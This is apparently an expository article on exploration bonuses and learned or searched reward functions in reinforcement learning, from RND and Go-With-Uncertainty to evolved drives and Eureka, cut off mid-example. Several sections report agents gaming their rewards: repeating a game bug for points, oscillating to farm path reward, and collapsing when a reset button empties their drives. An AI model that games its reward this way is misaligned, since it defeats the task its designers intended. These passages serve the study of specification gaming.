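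*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeated the comparison on six Atari games and found RND best on three, including Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. RND's advantage does not extend to every game. Kayal and colleagues cite an earlier study of Atari games suggesting that RND and three other exploration methods did no better than occasional random actions.

### The noisy TV

Suppose an agent earns a bonus for every wrong prediction about the next image, and a television in its maze shows static. The agent can't learn to predict static, so it earns the most by staying in front of the screen. This is called the "noisy TV" problem. A coin the agent could flip forever would have the same effect. Forbes and colleagues cite a programmer who ran into a version of the problem while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the graphics for bushes are naturally noisy.

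An agent can predict an outcome wrongly because it has seen too little data or because the outcome is truly random. More experience reduces only the first kind of error, so a useful bonus rewards only that kind.

RND avoids part of the problem because its target network always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor always has a right answer to learn. But a screen that shows a different random picture every time can still earn the agent a bonus for a long time, because the predictor has never trained on those pictures.

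Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, proposed rewarding learning progress instead of error. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next image. The other estimates how large the first network's error would have been on this kind of step before its latest round of training. The bonus is

log(expected old error) − log(current error)

If training cuts the error from 0.08 to 0.02, the bonus is log 4, or about 1.4. If the error on the static is still 0.08 after training, the bonus is zero.

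Under simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues proved that the bonus is at least proportional to the information the network gained from the new data, so a large gain guarantees a large bonus. The proof sets no upper limit on the bonus, which means a large one could still come from a small gain.

They tested this in a version of Mountain Car with an extra control that replaced what the agent saw with random numbers. They measured how much of the state space each method visited, over five runs:

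| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt the learning progress method the least, but without noise that method was far from the best. With noise, its lead over the disagreement method is smaller than the spread between its own runs. The method in the last row ignores anything the agent cannot control, and it probably failed because the agent controlled the noise here.

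On Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues reported that an agent rewarded for learning progress reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. The bonus rose sharply when the agent entered an unfamiliar region at around 20 million steps, and then guided the agent toward states with high rewards. This is evidence of faster early learning in one game, but it doesn't show whether the method would reach a higher final score than RND.

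### A display that teaches nothing

Noise also causes a more basic problem. Even a perfectly trained agent may prefer varied but uninformative experience because its bonus rewards such experience. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026), Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett built a small environment to work out exactly which bonuses have this fault.

The environment is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns its display off. In play mode, the display stays on and shows digits and colors when the agent presses buttons, but the machine never reveals whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. It already knows the rule behind the display, including the probability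 of each color, so watching the display teaches it nothing about the machine.

Viteri and colleagues say that one way of acting explores at least as well as another if its records could be used to reproduce the other's. By this definition, inspecting explores strictly better than playing. An agent that inspected knows the display's rule, so it can reproduce play mode's records by generating display outputs with the right probabilities and copying the alarm signals from its own record. An agent that played cannot reproduce the startup answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or might never ring. In one of those two cases, the agent's guess is wrong at least half the time.

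| Bonus | What it rewards | Choice in the alarm environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count | observations seen rarely | play, if the total covers 64 steps or more |
| Surprise | observations the agent thought unlikely | play, at any discount below 1 |
| Empowerment | the agent's influence on a later observation | play, at any discount below 1 |
| Information gain | reduction in uncertainty about the machine | inspection, at any discount below 1 |
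| Brier gain | squared change in the agent's beliefs | inspection, at any discount below 1 |
| Hellinger and absolute change | other measures of how far beliefs move | inspection |

The count, surprise and empowerment bonuses favor play for different reasons. With the display off, the agent sees the same blank reading almost every time, so its count bonus shrinks. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects earns at most about 16 in count bonuses, while one that keeps pressing one of the play buttons earns about 23. The surprise bonus rewards each random color, even though the agent predicts the two colors with equal probability. Empowerment rewards the agent's influence over the digit, which it can change by pressing a button but loses when the display is blank.

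The bonuses for changes in belief do not reward the display, since the display changes no beliefs about the machine. Two of them still fail in other cases. In one example, the agent can learn four hidden bits at once, or three of them one by one and never the fourth. The 16 possible combinations are equally likely. Measured by absolute change, learning all four bits at once moves the agent's beliefs by 1.875, while learning each single bit moves them by 1, for a total of 3. An agent rewarded for absolute change therefore learns only three bits. An agent rewarded for information gain learns all four, because its reward is four bits instead of three.

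Information gain has a weakness too. Without discounting, every policy in the alarm environment earns the same total of two bits, because an agent that listens forever will eventually hear any alarm that rings. The bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to inspect. Viteri and colleagues proved that undiscounted information gain always favors better exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. The proof does not apply to the alarm environment, because the delay there could be any whole number.

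They also constructed a score that rewards every improvement in exploration. It adds up how badly an agent's records reproduce each experiment the agent might have run instead. No general algorithm can compute this score, but a limited version beat Brier gain in 18 of 22 small environments, tied in two and lost in two. An earlier test with fewer target experiments produced no wins over Brier gain.

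All these results concern agents that maximize their bonus perfectly in environments designed to expose a fault, so they do not measure how often the fault matters in a game. They do show that better optimization would not remove it, because the agent that chooses the display is already maximizing its bonus.

### Repaying the bonus

A bonus can conflict with the task even without noise. RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge tend to "dance with skulls", seeking out dangerous enemies because narrow escapes are rare and so keep earning bonuses. Forbes and colleagues worked out a simpler case in a grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The agent also gets a bonus of α/n on its n-th visit to a cell in an episode. Each step of delay reduces the discounted goal reward by a fraction 1 − γ, which is 0.005 when γ is 0.995. With α = 0.025, a second visit to a cell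 earns 0.0125, a third about 0.008 and a fourth about 0.006. The agent therefore gains by turning back and forth on the spot for about three steps before moving on.

To remove this incentive, Forbes and colleagues gave novelty bonuses the safe, potential-based form from the 1999 theorem. Let U_t be the total discounted bonus that the agent will collect from step t onward. The bonus at that step is then U_t − γU_{t+1}, which has the potential-based form if the potential is −U_t. The program doesn't need U_t in advance, because it uses only the bonus itself. The form breaks down only at the end of the episode, so the program gives all bonuses as usual and subtracts them at the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 at the start of a 100-step episode becomes a penalty of about 1.35 at the end, which is equivalent to exactly −0.5 at the start after discounting.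 The agent gains nothing overall from chasing novelty, and the best policy stays the best, provided each bonus depends only on what the agent has already done.

A bonus can help even if a penalty always cancels it at the end of the episode, because credit assignment is slow. The agent learns from the bonus quickly but takes much longer to connect it to the penalty, and in the meantime it explores.

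In the grid with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent with no bonus never learned the task. The ordinary bonus produced a policy that took 62 steps on average, after 6.1 million training steps. Repaying the bonuses at the end of each episode produced a 51-step policy after 1.3 million training steps, and repaying each bonus ten steps later produced a 38-step policy after 1.2 million. Both repaying methods first subtracted the average bonus from each reward. Without this adjustment, the end-of-episode version never learned the task, probably because the last step of every episode then carried a very large penalty, which made the area around the goal seem bad to the agent.

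When Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on the harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, none of them beat plain RND. Long episodes may be part of the reason, since at γ = 0.99 the amount subtracted to cancel a bonus 1,000 steps later is about 23,000 times the original bonus.

Their replacement, ADOPS, leaves the bonus alone unless it would change which action is best for the task. It compares the agent's value estimates for game points and for bonuses, then lowers the bonus just enough to keep a worse action from looking better, or raises it if a good action would otherwise look bad. ADOPS outperformed plain RND on Montezuma's Revenge, but its guarantee assumes correct value estimates, which an agent that has rarely scored does not have.

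### Go-Explore and Go-With-Uncertainty

A novelty bonus changes the reward the agent is trained to maximize, so the agent has to relearn its policy every time a place stops being new. Two methods avoid this by searching the game directly and training a policy only afterward.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the states it has reached. It repeatedly picks one, returns to it and explores from there. People decide which states count as the same by designing a way to divide the game's observations into cells. The method also needs the game to respond the same way to the same actions during the search.

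*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, Google Research, May 2026) removed both requirements. Its method, Go-With-Uncertainty, builds on Go-With-The-Winner, a search procedure from 1994. When 32 copies of an agent try the 20-step task together, about half fail at each step, and the procedure replaces them with clones of the survivors. The chance that all 32 fail the same step is about one in four billion, so the group will almost certainly pass all 20 steps after 640 individual tries. One agent alone would need about a million attempts.

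This only works if the program can see who failed. In Montezuma's Revenge, death shows that, but an agent can also survive indefinitely in a room it has already explored. Go-With-Uncertainty therefore uses RND's prediction error to decide which survivor to clone. On Montezuma's Revenge, the search runs like this:

1. The program starts four groups of 32 copies of the game, which Mhammedi and Cohan call particles.
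2. Each particle picks one random action and holds it for 5 to 15 steps, sometimes playing a different random action instead. It stops early if it scores or dies.
3. The program saves a checkpoint of each survivor, linked to the checkpoint it came from.
4. In each group, the winner is the survivor with the highest score. If several are tied, the one with the largest RND error wins.
5. Dead particles restart from the winner's checkpoint, while the other survivors continue from where they are.
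6. If a whole group dies, its particles go back one to three checkpoints and try again.
7. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's checkpoint. Groups with a lower score than the best one found so far restart from that one.

The search trains only the RND predictor, not a network that plays the game. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose winners at random instead of by uncertainty, the search never finished the first level.

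The search produces a list of checkpoints that leads to a high score, and a second phase turns that list into a policy. The agent starts near the end of the list, where success is only a few steps away. When at least 20% of its attempts match the list's score, the program moves the starting point a little earlier. Once the agent is starting from the beginning of the game, it must succeed 95% of the time. This backward method gives the agent an easy version of the task at every stage, as human-written milestones do, but here the milestones come from the search.

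| Game | RND | Go-Explore | Go-With-Uncertainty, search | Go-With-Uncertainty, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 6,945 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

The Go-Explore scores are for the version that uses no game-specific knowledge. Go-Explore searched in a deterministic game, while Mhammedi and Cohan's particles sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, which makes the game less predictable. The worst of their ten training runs on Montezuma's Revenge still scored 130,501.

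The search took at most 600 million frames per run, less than a third of what RND used in most runs. Training the policy afterwards took 15 to 20 billion frames, so the whole procedure used more than those RND runs.

#### Solutions and exploits

The trained policies scored about twice as much as the lists they learned from on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. In Montezuma's Revenge, some of the best policies learned a strategy that nobody had programmed. The key in the first room comes back after a while, so instead of crossing the level to find other keys, the agent walked back and forth between the first room and the next one until the key reappeared.

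The search also found a previously undocumented bug. If the player jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives points. The key then comes back, so the player can repeat this forever without leaving the level. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that recognizes the room and the jump and treats the particle as dead. To rule out an older known exploit, they also discarded test games in which the agent collected the same 1,000-point reward 30 times in a row.

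The returning key and the bug both raise the score by repeating a trick, and nothing in the search distinguished acceptable tricks from unacceptable ones. People judged which tricks were acceptable by looking at what the search had found. In a game, that takes an afternoon of watching replays, but it would be much harder for a task that nobody fully understands.

#### Robot hands

Mhammedi and Cohan also tried a simulated robot hand with 24 joints and a four-legged robot in a maze. The final policies worked from camera images alone:

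| Task | Frames until the search first succeeded (median) | Frames to train the policy (median) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer in a nail | 24,142 | 9.9 million | 100.0% |
| Open a door | 224,338 | 27.6 million | 98.1% |
| Move a ball to a target | 69,546 | 222 million | 95.2% |
| Cross the maze | 8.5 million | 119 million | 96.1% |

By their account, no earlier method had solved the three hand tasks from images with a sparse reward and without expert demonstrations.

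People still gave the search some task-specific help. On the hand tasks, it received a reward of 1 when the hand first touched the door handle, hammer or ball, and a particle counted as dead if the hand then lost contact. The second phase did not use this very simple milestone. In the maze, a particle died if the robot flipped over. In Pitfall!, the program kept resetting the game's 20-minute timer during the search, and any loss of points counted as death. These rules provide far less guidance than the usual hand-written dense reward, but each came from someone who knew the task.

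#### The need to go back

Both Go-Explore and Go-With-Uncertainty depend on returning to an earlier state. For the Atari games, the program saves the emulator's state and the most recent frames. For the robot hand, it saves the position and speed of every joint and the random seed that placed the objects. RND cannot return to earlier states, so part of the gap in scores comes from the other two methods' more powerful setup.

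A physical robot cannot reset its surroundings after dropping a glass. Mhammedi and Cohan answer that most robot training already takes place in simulation, and that only the search and the training need resets, not the finished policy. They see language models as an especially good fit, because going back to an earlier point in a text only requires restoring the text up to that point. Many real tasks have no accurate simulator, however, so the method cannot run its search.

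### Novelty without a goal

Novelty bonuses come close to the "unsupervised" part of the proposal, because the same RND code runs on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and a robot hand without a description of any of them. But the bonus contains no information about the objective. It helped in Montezuma's Revenge because the designers put the points behind doors and keys, so an agent that tries to see new rooms will also score.

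Without that structure, a novelty bonus helps very little. In the lock with 20 switches, every untried setting is equally new, so even a perfect bonus would only stop the agent from trying the same setting twice. That would cut the expected number of attempts from about a million to about half a million.

Even in a structured environment, many new things are useless. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot at a desk that could explore by hitting the surface at many different speeds. Each speed would be new, but most people would start with the drawer or the objects on top. The method shows a vision-language model pairs of images from early exploration, asks which is more interesting, and trains a reward on the answers. The model gets a description of the environment but no task. In dull situations, the agent mostly seeks interesting ones, and once it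 finds one, it gives more weight to actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In simulations, it interacted more with keys, chests, drawers and other objects than an agent guided by uncertainty alone. Because the guidance comes from what people wrote and photographed before the training started, the agent is less likely to spend time hitting the desk, but perhaps also less likely to try something that no person would find interesting.

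## Searching for a reward function, and the shortcut that broke one

A novelty bonus is based on a guess that new experiences lead to success. A search can test such guesses by training an agent on each of many reward functions and keeping the function whose agent does best on the designer's goal.

### Optimal rewards

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, developed this idea from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favors reproduction, yet animals also enjoy eating, exploring and playing, presumably because those pleasures helped their ancestors reproduce. In the computational version, a fitness function F scores an agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is

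r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

where h is the record of an agent's life when it learns from r in one of a set of environments. Finding r* takes two nested loops:

1. The outer loop picks a candidate reward function.
2. In the inner loop, a new agent spends its whole life learning from that reward.
3. The program scores the life with F and averages over several environments.
4. The outer loop picks more candidates and finally keeps the one with the highest average.

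One candidate reward function rewards the agent whenever its fitness rises, so the best candidate can never do worse than this one. It can do better because the agent has a limited life and has to learn as it goes.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a 6 × 6 grid of four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contains food, but the agent has to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals the agent eats. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps.

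The search tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes (open, half-open or closed). In the best one for this version, the reward was 0.3 or 0.5 for eating, −0.05 per step for ordinary hunger, and only −0.01 for hunger in the moment after the agent opened a box. The agent therefore practiced opening the boxes while they were empty, and knew where they were when the food arrived. It then ran back and forth between them, since the walk usually took less time than waiting for one to close. Agents with the best reward function that rewarded only eating mostly waited beside one box.

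Nobody specified that playing with boxes would be useful. But Singh and colleagues decided that the reward could depend only on hunger and how far each box was open, and they picked the values to try after experimenting with the task.

### Learning the reward by gradient

Trying 54,000 rewards is practical only when each agent's life is short and simple. If the reward is a formula with adjustable parameters η, a program can instead calculate which way to adjust them. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) traces this approach through several earlier papers. In 2010, Jonathan Sorg and colleagues adjusted rewards this way during an agent's life, and in 2018 Zeyu Zheng and colleagues applied the idea to agents that adjust their policies directly.

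Suppose the policy has parameters θ, and the agent updates them to earn more of the task reward plus the learned reward:

θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the total reward with respect to θ)

The new parameters θ′ depend on η, because the learned reward influenced the update. By the chain rule, the effect of η on the task return is

(effect of η on θ′) × (effect of θ′ on the task return)

The program can therefore estimate how a slightly higher reward for, say, touching a key would have changed the agent's last update, and whether the agent would then have scored higher on the task. It then adjusts η with the sole aim of raising the task return. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues learned rewards over many agent lifetimes and found that these rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and after the environment's rules changed.

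Sparse rewards also cause trouble in the outer loop. If no agent ever completes the task, the estimated task return is zero for every η, so the gradient is no help in improving η. A search over very different rewards can still succeed if any of them happens to lead its agent to the goal.

### Four events and twelve numbers

Metoyer ran a search of this wider kind in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The reward imitates drives such as hunger by giving an agent four needs, each tied to an event that could occur in any of these worlds: seeing a view that is new in the episode, picking something up, dropping something, and changing a door's state or opening a box.

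Each need h is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. It grows by a refill rate at every step and falls by a certain amount, its relief, when its event happens. The total drive is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

and the agent's reward is the fall in V from one step to the next. A candidate reward therefore consists of twelve numbers: a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each event. Weights can be negative, which makes the event a penalty.

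The reward that won the main search had these values:

| Event | Weight | Time for the need to refill | Reward for the first event |
|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 258 steps | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | never | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | never | 0.24 |
| Door or box | 0.406 | never | 0.10 |

The first pickup takes that need from 0.5 to 0, so V falls by 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. A second pickup earns nothing. The rewards telescope like those from a potential, and the agent's total reward cannot exceed its starting drive of 0.64. This reward differs slightly from the safe form in the 1999 theorem because it leaves out the discount and does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode.

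Metoyer used two methods to search for the twelve numbers. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes it toward the best ones. The other method drew candidates at random. Each method tried 120 candidates on two tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. UnlockPickup also involves a key and a door. Metoyer trained three agents per candidate on each task, for 1,440 runs, and used another 120 runs to retest the top three candidates from each method. The 1,560 runs cost about $22 in computing.

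The learning score is the share of recent episodes in which the agent succeeded, averaged over the whole training run. An agent that learns almost immediately scores near 1, and one that never learns scores 0. Before the search started, Metoyer published the protocol, including all the planned tests, in a public repository.

The three best CMA-ES candidates scored 0.68 to 0.71 in the search but only 0.50 to 0.60 when retested with new random seeds, probably because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The random-search finalists rose from 0.51–0.61 to 0.62–0.63. Metoyer's tentative explanation is that only four choices mattered much: positive weights on pickups and doors, and no refill for either. A random draw gets all four right about one time in 16, so 120 draws would contain seven or eight good candidates.

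### A task outside the search

The real test was KeyCorridor, a task the search had not used. It has several closed doors, with the key in a side room and the target behind a locked door. Metoyer trained 20 new agents per method on each task and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

| Reward | KeyCorridor (not in the search) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
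|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004, solved 0 | 0.286, solved 8 | 0.003, solved 0 |
| Novelty (visit counts) | 0.064, solved 0 | 0.603, solved 17 | 0.006, solved 0 |
| Random-search winner | 0.298, solved 0 | 0.867, solved 20 | 0.294, solved 3 |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457, solved 4 | 0.837, solved 20 | 0.349, solved 8 |
| Earlier hand-designed reward | 0.768, solved 20 | 0.903, solved 20 | 0.073, solved 1 |

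The winning reward from the CMA-ES search beat the first three rewards on KeyCorridor, as predicted in the protocol. But agents trained with it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents trained with the hand-designed reward solved it in all 20.

The hand-designed reward came from an earlier study by the same researcher. It had an advantage on KeyCorridor because its pickup event counted only keys and its door event counted only opening the door that started out locked. The searched reward could use up its door reward on the first door the agent opened, which might be one on the way to the key. Metoyer suggests this explains the gap but did not test it, and the hand-designed reward's needs also kept refilling, unlike those of the searched reward. On UnlockPickup, where both rewards used generic events, the searched one did much better.

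KeyCorridor is also fairly similar to the two training tasks, because all three involve a key and a locked door. Metoyer had rejected two other candidates for the unseen task as too hard for the baselines and one as too easy. The result is good evidence that generic drives can help on a similar task, but little evidence about whether they help on a task with a different structure.

### A button that empties every need

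MiniGrid has a "done" action, which does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer made it set all four needs to zero, then trained 20 new agents on DoorKey with the winning reward function from the CMA-ES search. Taking this action at the start of an episode lowers the drive from 0.64 to 0, so the agent immediately earns everything the searched reward can give. Before running the test, Metoyer predicted from this calculation that learning would collapse.

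The learning score fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. The score with the button was also lower than the 0.286 that agents reached when trained on the task reward alone, but that comparison is less certain because it used different seeds and scores varied widely between runs.

Once the agent has pressed the button, the pickup need stays at zero, so picking up the key earns no reward, and the rewards that guided agents through the task are gone.

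Even so, the agents were not maximizing their reward. In a typical DoorKey layout, the shortest route to the goal takes about 17 steps and earns a task reward of about 0.82 after discounting. An agent that presses the button once and then solves the task therefore earns about 1.46, while one that never solves it can earn at most 0.64, so the best behavior under the changed reward still solves the task. The agents' behavior instead stayed close to random, and late in training they pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from an agent choosing at random among seven actions.

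An earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), checked this more thoroughly for the hand-designed reward. In four DoorKey setups, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without a reset button and 2 of 80 with one. On each of 200 sampled layouts, at least one way of solving the task earned 1.46 or more in total, while the most an agent could earn without solving it was 0.75. The trained agents earned about 0.7. The soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball had found the best behavior for a badly chosen reward. These agents instead failed to find the best behavior for a reward that still favored solving the task, and capping the total reward does not prevent that kind of failure.

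A small penalty for pressing the button fixed the problem in one of these setups. With no penalty, 1 of 20 agents solved DoorKey. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 did, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did, though they learned more slowly than agents without a button.

### Why the search gave no protection

The search scored each candidate in worlds where "done" did nothing. Two rewards that worked equally well there got equal scores, even if adding a reset button would have made only one of them fail.

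The form of the reward made the problem worse. If one event empties a need, the agent earns w × 0.5² for the first such event and exactly the same for resetting that need. A positive weight on pickups therefore helps an agent learn to fetch keys but makes the button equally attractive. The button would have been worthless at the start only if a candidate's negative weights offset its positive ones, and nothing in the search favored such candidates.

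The search probably did protect against an exploit that could occur in its worlds. In the earlier study, agents whose needs refilled quickly sometimes learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly. None of 20 agents did this when a need took 160 steps to refill completely, but 9 did at 40 steps and 18 did at 30. An agent stuck in this loop would have scored badly in the search, and in the winning reward, the needs for pickups and drops never refill.

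Metoyer recommends searching across tasks with different structures and adding any exploits that designers anticipate to the worlds used for the search. Adding exploits would help with a reset button, which is now a known problem, but it also brings back some human guidance, because a person has to think of each exploit first.

Small grid worlds are useful for this kind of study because runs take little enough computing to repeat hundreds of times, and because researchers can calculate how much the best behavior would earn. Without that calculation, the collapse would look like an agent sensibly choosing easy rewards. But Metoyer put the button there on purpose, so the test can't show how often a richer environment would contain something similar, or how easily agents would find it. The test also used a single learning algorithm with fixed settings. A learner that explored better might press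 the button once and go on to the goal, since that earns more. A more capable agent in a complicated environment might also find exploits that do earn more than the task.

### Ranking attempts by their sparse reward

Another approach learns a reward during training from the agent's own attempts. Farzan Memarian and colleagues introduced it for single agents in 2021, and Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, extended it to groups:

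1. The agents train for a while on the current learned reward, and the program saves 16-step segments of what they do.
2. The program draws 8,192 pairs of segments and checks which segment in each pair earned more of the task's own reward.
3. A neural network, which assigns a reward to every observation and action, adjusts so that the better segment gets the higher total.
4. The agents continue training on the new reward, which replaces the task reward completely.

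Abboud and Gal proved that the learned reward leaves each agent's best responses to the others unchanged if the environment is deterministic and the learned reward ranks every pair of complete attempts in the same order as the task reward. The group's Nash equilibria, the situations in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, therefore stay the same. In practice, the network only approximates the task reward's ranking from samples.

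The theorem also limits how much an exactly matching reward could help. If the task gives a reward only for complete success, every failed attempt scores zero, so the learned reward must also give all failed attempts the same total and cannot favor a near miss. It can help with credit assignment by spreading the reward for a success over the steps that led to it, but the agents still have to find the first success some other way.

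The tests did not use such a strict reward. Agents moved through a 20 × 20 map full of obstacles, each heading for one goal after another. A path-planning program marked a route for each agent, which earned 0.01 for every marked cell it entered. Abboud and Gal made this reward sparse by holding it back and paying the sum every 10, 20 or 30 steps. The total task reward that 16 agents collected, with each learning independently, was:

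| Delay | No shaping | Distance-based potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 steps | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 30 steps | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

Although the ARMS agents collected so much reward, they almost never reached their goals. At a delay of 20 steps, the whole group reached 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. The agents had learned to step back and forth, earning the small path reward about half the time. The learned reward had reinforced an exploit already present in the task's reward, and because the agents kept repeating it, the network had few examples of anything better to learn from.

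To make the agents act more randomly, Abboud and Gal raised one setting from 0.023 to 0.35. As a group, the agents then reached about 0.031 goals per step, or eight per episode, though results varied a lot between test runs. With the higher setting, ARMS agents had 1.96 collisions per step on 50 new maps, compared with 2.88 without shaping. ARMS still needs people to plan the routes, choose the path reward and notice when agents are oscillating.

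### Evolving a measure of interestingness

A program that invents mathematical definitions and conjectures needs a way to decide which to develop. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied the two-level search to this problem in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. In the inner loop, an agent builds a theory by combining existing concepts, guided by a short Python program that scores how interesting each concept is. In the outer loop, a language model rewrites the best of these programs to produce new ones.

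The outer loop's goal was a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook, and a similar list of 67 for a finite field with 27 elements. A scoring program did well if its agent rediscovered many items on the list within 60 seconds. Tsoukalas and colleagues started the agent from three different sets of concepts and counted the average number of items it found:

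| How the agent scored concepts | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Programs a language model wrote in one try | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Best hand-written measure (prefers simple concepts) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Evolved programs | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved programs with a library of reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

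A language model's first attempts were barely better than chance, so most of the gain came from repeated testing. The library, the paper's main innovation, helped slightly from one of three starting points and hurt from the other two. Results from the starting point where it helped also varied much more between runs. The library sped up the early search but then made new programs too similar to each other.

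Starting from basic arithmetic, the agent found powers and prime numbers, but it did much worse at finding the conjectures on the list. The evolved programs also gave equality too high a score, which led the agent to produce many redundant statements. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, and newer models would probably do better.

The measure is automatic in that nobody wrote the scoring rule, but people supplied the answers the search used to judge it. It learned to find what textbook authors already considered worth including. An agent could use the measure to explore beyond that list, but the search would have no way to check whether anything found there was interesting.

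### Learning the learning rule

A more ambitious approach is to keep the reward fixed and search for the rule the agent uses to learn from it. People designed one such rule, the temporal difference update, by hand. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a rule found by searching only in toy environments. Agents trained with it played Atari games reasonably well.

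In *disco rl*, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale at Google DeepMind. Each agent in a large population plays in its own environment, and one shared neural network determines how all of them update their policies and predictions. The program measures how well the agents perform and uses a gradient to adjust the shared network, as in the reward-learning method above. The network starts out random, so the first learning rule is useless, but the rule improves as the process repeats.

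The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody defines. Oh and colleagues found that, after training, some of these predicted upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's future behavior would be. An agent can use such predictions to recognize that it is doing well before the reward arrives, as it can with a shaping reward.

The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. An online summary, *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its Atari score as 13.86, on the usual scale where a human player scores 1, and says that it beat earlier hand-designed rules. The Atari score is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme games don't dominate it. Disco57 also worked on games outside the search, including the dungeon game NetHack. A second version, Disco103, came from a search that included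 two more sets of environments, and it was stronger.

Oh and colleagues' rule needs no task-specific hints for a new game, and the agent still maximizes the game's own reward. But the search could improve the rule only by comparing agents that earned different amounts of reward, so it needed environments where at least some agents scored. This type of search can also take thousands of months of processor time on specialized AI chips, and learned rules often transfer poorly to new environments, according to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In their comparison, language models could find good learning algorithms with far fewer trials, but only if they started from a good algorithm written by people.

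## Language models that write reward functions for robots

Metoyer's search could only set twelve numbers in a formula that a person had written. A language model can write the whole formula as a program, drawing on what its training text contained about robots, physics and other people's rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which most later work copies or competes with, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write rewards for simulated robots.

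### Eureka's loop

Like the searches for optimal rewards, Eureka looks for the reward function whose agent does best on a separate measure of success, F. For each task it works like this:

1. A script copies the parts of the simulator's source code that define what the robot can observe and do. It leaves out any reward the code already contains.
2. GPT-4 reads this code, a short description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards. It then writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
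3. The program trains a new policy on each candidate.
4. It scores every trained policy with F.
5. For the best candidate, it writes a summary of the training run, listing F and the value of each term in the reward at several points along the way.
6. GPT-4 reads the best candidate and its summary, and writes 16 new candidates.

A search lasts five rounds and returns the best reward function from any of them. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so each task took up to 400 training runs. This was practical because their simulator runs on graphics processors, which can make training up to a thousand times faster.

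Writing 16 candidates at once also guards against programs that crash. If 80% of GPT-4's programs failed to run, the chance of all 16 failing would be about 3%. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 ran.

Step 5 includes the summary because F can show that a reward worked badly but not why. For example, the summary may show that one term stayed constant throughout training. The agent cannot learn from a constant term, so GPT-4 can rescale or replace it.

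### A reward before and after revision

One of the paper's examples is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
turn_error = how far the object is from its target orientation (0 to 1)
gap        = distance from the object to the nearest fingertip
spin       = how fast the object is turning

BEFORE
  reward = exp(-20 * turn_error) + gap

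AFTER
  penalty = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5, otherwise 0
  reward  = 0.5 * exp(-30 * turn_error)
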